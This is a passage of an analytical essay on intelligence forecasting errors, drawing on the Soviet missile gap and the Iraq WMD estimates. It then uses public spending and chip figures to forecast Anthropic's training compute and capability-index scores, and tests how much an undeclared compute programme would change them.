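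| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The first forecast, of 140–200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, was 35 to 50 times too high but only two to three years early. The Soviet force had 91 launchers in mid-1963, and the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* put the force at 205–235 in mid-1964.

The Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6, its first ICBM, which had persuaded analysts that it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was enormous, needed elaborate support facilities and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor, the SS-7. The tests continued partly because the same rocket launched Soviet spacecraft.

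Analysts knew that capacity differed from intention. In January 1960 the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap because the agencies now asked what the Soviet Union intended to do, not what it could do. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Office of the Historian's text of the August 1960 estimate, shows that the agencies still had no answer and no direct evidence of the missile production rate. They tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the result changed too much with the assumptions.

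The agencies had evidence that the programme was small. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of about 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but the agencies found no sign of such an effort. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. But other analysts pointed out that the U-2 had left much of the country unphotographed. In a footnote to the August estimate, the Army correctly objected that rejecting this negative evidence led to overestimates.

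The Air Force, which operated the American bombers and most of the long-range missiles, gave the highest forecast each time. Parkinson and Potter find that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests. That doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. The Air Force also believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and that the other agencies were missing hidden sites. The Army and Navy gave the most accurate forecasts, but those forecasts also suited their interests, because they competed with the Air Force for money. An analyst who knew each service's interests could have predicted the order of the forecasts, but couldn't have told from that which was correct.

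### How satellites settled it

An American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and another, launched that December, photographed an ICBM site. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, said that the supposedly large ICBM force was a bluff. That September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force dissented again, putting the mid-1961 force at about 50. Day argues in *Of myths and missiles* that proof came only with a satellite mission late in 1961, so Air Force generals could still argue for the worst case until then.

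The September estimate also contained a new forecast for mid-1963, which the agencies built up from launch complexes instead of factory output. Each complex had eight launchers. The high case assumed that the Soviet Union had eight complexes under construction, would start four more by the end of the year and already had 25 launchers:

(8 + 4) × 8 + 25 = 121

The low case assumed six complexes under construction, two more to come and 10 existing launchers:

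(6 + 2) × 8 + 10 = 74

The agencies rounded these figures to a range of 75–125 launchers. The actual number was 91, while the Air Force had forecast about 250. The method worked because a complex took at least a year and a half to build, so most of the launchers that would be ready in mid-1963 were already under construction or about to be.

The estimate also showed that much of the Soviet effort had gone into medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had about 250–300 launchers for them, most within range of Europe. The year before, the agencies had forecast 250 for mid-1961, which was about right, but they had greatly overestimated the number of missiles that could reach the United States.

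### Forecasts that were too low

In March 1963, US intelligence agencies saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match the American number of intercontinental weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963). In 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers and the United States had 1,054.

In a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter examined 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defence secretaries had given Congress from 1962 onwards. The top of the forecast range exceeded the actual number in only 9 cases, the midpoint did so in 2, and the bottom never did.

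That is strong evidence of a consistent error, but weaker than 51 separate failures would be, because many of the forecasts covered the same few programmes in successive years. Wohlstetter's series also begins just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the largest overestimates. He counted weapons, so his series is of little use for judging whether Washington overestimated their quality.

The 1963 judgment may have been correct when the agencies made it. Soviet leaders were humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, watched the United States build about a thousand ICBMs, and replaced Khrushchev in 1964. The agencies had warned in their September 1961 estimate that Soviet leaders might not yet have decided how large a force they wanted, in which case there was no decision for spies to discover.

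For those years, a forecast that assumed full capacity would have done much better, although the same assumption had failed in 1960. The September 1961 estimate put the feasible rate at 100 or possibly 150 new launchers a year from about 1963. At 150 a year, the total would have grown from 91 launchers in mid-1963 to almost 1,500 by late 1972, close to the actual number.

### Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and watched its purchases of parts for gas centrifuges, the usual machines for enriching uranium. Iraq was also building electromagnetic separators, which enrich uranium by a method from the Manhattan Project. Most analysts considered the method obsolete and assumed that Iraq would not use it. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, but inspectors later found more than 20. American intelligence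 had expected an Iraqi bomb in the late 1990s, but the inspectors' findings suggested that Iraq could have built one several years earlier.

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including at least 100 and possibly 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Most agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could make a bomb between 2007 and 2009. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted the nuclear programme.

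Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. The CIA thought they were centrifuge parts, but specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Analysts also read gaps in Iraq's records as signs of concealment, because Iraq had concealed so much before. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the earlier failure had made analysts more willing to believe in a hidden programme.

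### Two explanations

One common explanation is that analysts confuse what a rival could build with what it will build. This fits the bomber gap and, until 1960, the missile gap. In 1909, however, the Admiralty also overestimated how fast Germany could build. Some officials deliberately based their assessments on capacity. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that the important point was "what they can do when the need arises". A government can sensibly plan for a strong rival, because having too few ships may be worse than having too many, but readers are wrong to treat an estimate of capacity as the most likely outcome.

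Confusing capacity with intention can't explain the forecasts that were too low. In the mid-1960s, American officials underestimated the Soviet force because they assumed Soviet leaders would use only part of their capacity. The 2002 estimate was mainly wrong about what Iraq already had, which is a third kind of error.

Another explanation is that analysts overcorrect after each error. Iraq is the best example, since the commission traced a link between the two failures. British estimates of the German air force also went from too low to too high. The American record on Soviet forces fits less well, because the agencies overestimated bombers and then overestimated missiles too. Their correction in September 1961 gave an accurate forecast for the next two years, and the underestimates came later. Reversals are also weak evidence of overcorrection, because if each error were equally likely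 to be too high or too low, about half would reverse the previous one by chance.

Both explanations leave out a problem common to most of the cases. Analysts had only partial evidence about a programme, so they relied on a theory about the rival to estimate a number. When the theory was wrong, every estimate based on it was wrong in the same direction.

### Were these cases chosen because they failed?

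Historians study these episodes because they caused scares, arms spending or a war. A correct estimate, of medium-range missiles for example, would attract less scrutiny, so the cases can show how forecasts fail but not how often.

Several American estimates were right: the 1954 bomber forecast, the medium-range missile estimates and the September 1961 forecast for mid-1963. These don't give a success rate either, because anyone searching a large set of estimates can find some that were right. Wohlstetter's method was fairer because he scored a whole series, but his choice of starting year affected the result. A proper test would fix the period and the weapons before looking at the outcomes, then score every forecast.

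Forecasts can also change what they predict. Fear of a missile gap helped justify the American build-up of the early 1960s, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to expand their own force. In such cases, a forecast's accuracy depends partly on how the rival responds to it.

### How far AI resembles these cases

An AI data centre, like Krupp's workshops, shows what its owner could do but not how the owner will use it. Satellites therefore can't settle questions about AI as they settled the missile gap. Counting launchers measured the force that could strike first because a missile needed a launcher, but a count of chips has no such direct link to capability.

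Forecasters can also overlook the actual bottleneck. The Admiralty watched guns when armour was delaying German ships, and a forecaster who counts chip orders may miss a delay in the electricity supply. In both cases an early order is poor evidence of early completion, and construction already under way is better evidence. Data centres take about two years to build, roughly as long as the Soviet launch complexes did, so forecasters can estimate computing capacity over that period by counting sites under construction, the method that worked in September 1961.

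Outsiders can test a released AI model, unlike a rival's missile. American analysts could track SS-6 test flights but could not fire one, and four years passed between the first announced test and the estimate that ended belief in a missile gap. An outsider who overestimates an AI developer can find out within days of a release. The release of GPT-5 showed almost at once that ranking models by training compute could put them in the wrong order.

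A trained model is also much easier to copy than a missile. The Soviet Union needed two years of construction to go from 4 to 91 launchers. A developer can copy a model as soon as training ends, and the number of copies it can run depends mainly on its inference compute. A rival that steals the model doesn't need to repeat the training, and one that distills it needs much less compute than the original developer used. A country's training capacity is therefore a poor upper limit on the models it can have.

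The advantage of testing applies only to released models. A new missile had to fly before its owner could rely on it, and American sensors could detect the flights. A laboratory can use an unreleased model without a comparable detectable event, so public test scores set only a lower limit on the laboratory's capabilities. Inlow's reasoning about missing evidence still applies to a separate frontier programme, but not to a secret model inside a known laboratory.

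## A capability forecast worked through from public figures

Anthropic has published enough about its spending for an outsider to forecast a capability score from it. Tom's Hardware calculated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $12 billion.

### From $12 billion to FLOP

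To convert this sum into training compute, a forecaster has to assume the final run's share of it, the cost of an H100-equivalent hour and the chips' utilisation. The table uses rounded ranges based on the companies and rental prices discussed earlier.

| Step | Assumption | Lowest result | Highest result | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final run | 10–25% of $12 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion | 2.5 |
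| Chip time | $1.50–3.00 an hour | 0.4 billion hours | 2.0 billion hours | 5 |
| Training compute | 15–35% utilisation | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 11.7 |

The last step uses the H100's 16-bit peak, at which one chip performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Training with 8-bit numbers would double both ends of the range. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

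The 10–25% covers every model that a company released in a year, so assigning the whole share to one model gives a high estimate of that model's training compute. If Anthropic spent only half of that money on its largest run, the run used half as much compute as estimated.

Known contracts give some idea of the price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour for long cloud contracts in 2025. In 2026, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, short-term rental prices rose by more than 40% between February and July 2026. Anthropic hasn't published its average price, but $1.50 to $3.00 an hour is plausible for a company with both old contracts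 and expensive new ones.

### Independent and shared errors

Training compute reaches 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP only if Anthropic gave the final run the largest share, paid the lowest price and achieved the highest utilisation. If each range is a 90% interval, the true value has a 5% chance of lying beyond each end. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all three values lie beyond their favourable ends is 1 in 8,000.

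Independent errors partly cancel, so a forecaster should not multiply the ranges together. On a logarithmic scale, the width of the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squared widths:

√(0.40² + 0.30² + 0.37²) = 0.62

The three widths are the base-10 logarithms of 2.5, 2 and 2.3. A width of 0.62 means the highest value is 4.2 times the lowest, so the range is 3.6 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, that range equals about 11 months of progress, compared with 18 months for the full range in the table.

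The range is wider if errors in the assumptions tend to push the estimate in the same direction. A company with skilled engineers and buyers, for instance, might get both high utilisation and low prices. If all three errors always moved together, the 90% interval would widen to the full 11.7-fold range, and it would be wider still if any assumed range was too narrow.

Some shared errors cancel, however. The 10–25% share comes from estimates of what other companies' final runs cost, which assume a rental price for chips. If chip time cost more everywhere than assumed, final runs took a larger share of spending, but each dollar also bought less chip time, so the two corrections offset each other in the calculation for Anthropic.

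### Counting chips instead of dollars

Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each developer uses offer a check that starts from chips. They cover research, training and inference, and measure compute in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
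| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

Epoch AI (2026) produces these figures with Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the developer's compute, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median result, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

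For Google DeepMind, the simulation starts with the 5.0 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. About 69% of these, or 3.4 million, were in operation. Google's cloud business used about half of those, and Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of that half and 57% of the other. DeepMind's overall share is therefore 46%, or 1.58 million.

The intervals for these steps span factors of 1.4 for the chips owned, 1.6 for the share in operation and 2.1 for DeepMind's share. Multiplying them gives 4.6, but the square-root rule gives 2.5, which matches the width of Epoch AI's simulated interval. The simulation therefore adds little here to a hand calculation. Its accuracy also depends on the assumed shares, and Epoch AI says that estimating DeepMind's requires significant guesswork.

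Epoch AI based its figure for Anthropic on a leaked memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplied this by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a rate that accounts for Anthropic's mix of chips. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so its estimate may be too low.

### Combining two estimates

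Anthropic's chip count can also be estimated from its compute bill, which was about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $13.6 billion. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each, that would pay for 520,000 to 1.03 million H100-equivalents running continuously.

A forecaster can combine this with Epoch AI's estimate by averaging their logarithms and giving more weight to the more precise one:

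ln(combined) = (w₁ × ln x₁ + w₂ × ln x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the estimates. Each weight w is 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the estimate's logarithm. A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations, so s = ln(high / low) / 3.29.

| Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | 730,000 | 520,000–1.03 million | 51% |
| Data-centre power | 1.19 million | 840,000–1.72 million | 49% |
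| Both | 930,000 | 720,000–1.19 million | |

The formula doesn't account for how well the estimates agree, and these two agree poorly. If both intervals are right, a gap this large should occur in only about one in ten cases. Epoch AI noticed a similar conflict in the 2025 figures, where Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity but paid only 42% as much for compute. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's custom chips from Amazon and Google may be cheaper, or that much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

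Evidence about individual data centres favours the higher estimate. Epoch AI calculates that two Amazon sites alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A total of 730,000 would leave little room for the many other chips Anthropic rents.

The combined count implies that Anthropic paid about $1.67 an hour, less than the $2.12 in the middle of the assumed range. At the lower price, the estimate of its training compute rises from 7.3 × 10^26 to 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate's range narrows only from 4.2-fold to 3.8-fold, because the chip count doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the final run's share or its utilisation. Calculating training compute separately from dollars and from chips, then combining the results as if they were independent, would give a 2.7-fold range. That is too narrow, because both calculations would use the same guesses for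 share and utilisation.

Averaging also helps less when estimates share a source, because their errors tend to be correlated. Averaging two equally precise estimates multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √((1 + r) / 2), where r is the correlation between their errors. This reduces the standard deviation by 29% if the errors are independent (r = 0), by 13% if r = 0.5, and not at all if the errors are identical (r = 1).

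Epoch AI based both parts of its $6.8 billion estimate for Anthropic's 2025 compute spending on one article in The Information. Suppose one forecaster estimates Anthropic's chips from the training cost and another from the total. If the article's source had outdated projections, both will be wrong in the same direction. The two estimates count as one, even if they agree, because they rely on the same article.

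However, shared errors can make a growth rate more reliable. The Information also reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on compute in 2024, which implies 2.7-fold growth. Epoch AI assumes an error of about 20% in each year's figure and a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors. The 90% interval for growth is then 2.3 to 3.3, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 if the errors were independent.

### From FLOP to a capability score

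Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's estimated 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP is 46 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues put the gain at roughly 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the increase adds 15 points.

Better methods must account for the rest. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. Over the three and a quarter years from GPT-4 to June 2026, that adds 16 to 29 points, for a predicted score of 157 to 170. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, scores about 162. The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues gives 164, but they derived it from the same index, which partly explains the close match.

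Uncertainty about efficiency spreads the prediction over 13 points. The 3.8-fold range in training compute accounts for a spread of only 5 points, and including it raises the total to just 14, since the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This forecast would therefore hardly improve even if Anthropic published its exact training compute.

### A year ahead

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by starting from the test scores of current models, in this case Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and predicting only how much those scores will change.

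Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts annual growth in compute spending at about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's accounts support the fourfold figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses for January to September rose 329% from a year earlier, to 4.3 times the previous level.

If prices stay the same and the final run's share doesn't change, training compute grows as fast as spending:

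| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Score in September 2026 | 164 | 166 |
| Added by compute | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Added by methods (sixfold gain in efficiency) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Compute forecast for September 2027 | 176 | 177 |
| Extrapolation at 14–15 points a year | 178–179 | 180–181 |

The forecasts differ by only two to four points, or up to about three months of progress. Both methods predict an improvement of more than 8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

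Prices matter more to this forecast than the difference between fourfold and threefold growth. If a dollar buys 49% more compute after a year, in line with the trend in chip prices, Anthropic gains 7.0 points from compute instead of 5.4. If rental prices rise by 40%, it gains 4.1. That could happen if Anthropic keeps renting expensive capacity at short notice, as it did in the third quarter.

Growth estimates also depend on the method. Epoch AI's power figures imply that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, while its spending figures imply 3.2-fold. The two methods give nearly the same estimate for the end of that year. Anthropic's apparent growth of 5.7-fold in the table of developers is even less reliable, because Epoch AI used spending for 2024 and power for 2025, so part of that growth may come only from the change of method.

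### Slowdowns, accelerations and the leader

Compute figures are most useful when compute growth is about to slow, because extrapolating past scores would still predict a gain of 14–15 points for the coming year even if construction had stopped. If Anthropic's compute only doubled in that year, the extra compute would add 2.7 points instead of 5.4, and the total gain would fall from 12.4 points to 9.7. The total could fall to 6.2 if progress on better methods depends on compute for experiments and slows in proportion.

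There are reasons to expect a slowdown eventually. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the total, fourfold growth would require the world's capital expenditure on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Forecasters can anticipate such limits because capital expenditure is fairly predictable over short periods. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion.

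Compute figures can reveal an acceleration only if compute causes it. Anthropic's spending grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and 4.3-fold in 2026, and that faster growth would add less than two index points a year. But METR attributed the acceleration it found inside the company mainly to AI-assisted research. Anthropic redacted the details, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

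The figures also aren't enough to tell which laboratory leads. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent, the probability that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind at the end of 2025 is only about 60%. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic, yet OpenAI and Anthropic had the leading scores that Epoch AI reported in September 2026. Anthropic's faster growth in spending adds about one index point a year, which a modest difference in methods could easily outweigh.

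### Adding an undeclared programme

Suppose an undeclared programme has 500,000 H100-equivalents and uses all of them for research and training. At $1.67 an hour, Anthropic's $12 billion rents about 820,000 for a year. If the programme divides its compute as Anthropic is assumed to, its final run would use about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Its best model would score about 2 points below Anthropic's if its methods were equally good, and about 9 points below if they were a year out of date.

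The undeclared chips could also belong to Anthropic. Its research compute would then be 1.32 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 times the declared amount. The extra compute would add about 2 index points, equivalent to seven weeks of progress at the frontier. A year later, after fourfold growth, the declared amount would be 3.3 million. If the undeclared amount stayed at 500,000, it would add only about half a point, raising the forecast for September 2027 from 176 to 177.

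A hidden programme would need about 36 times Anthropic's research compute, or 29 million H100-equivalents, to be a full year (14 points) ahead through compute alone. Manufacturers had sold only about 20 million by the end of 2025. Even at the highest estimate of how much compute raises scores, 11 points per tenfold increase, the programme would need about 15 million. Much of a lead that large would therefore have to come from better methods, which chip counts don't measure.
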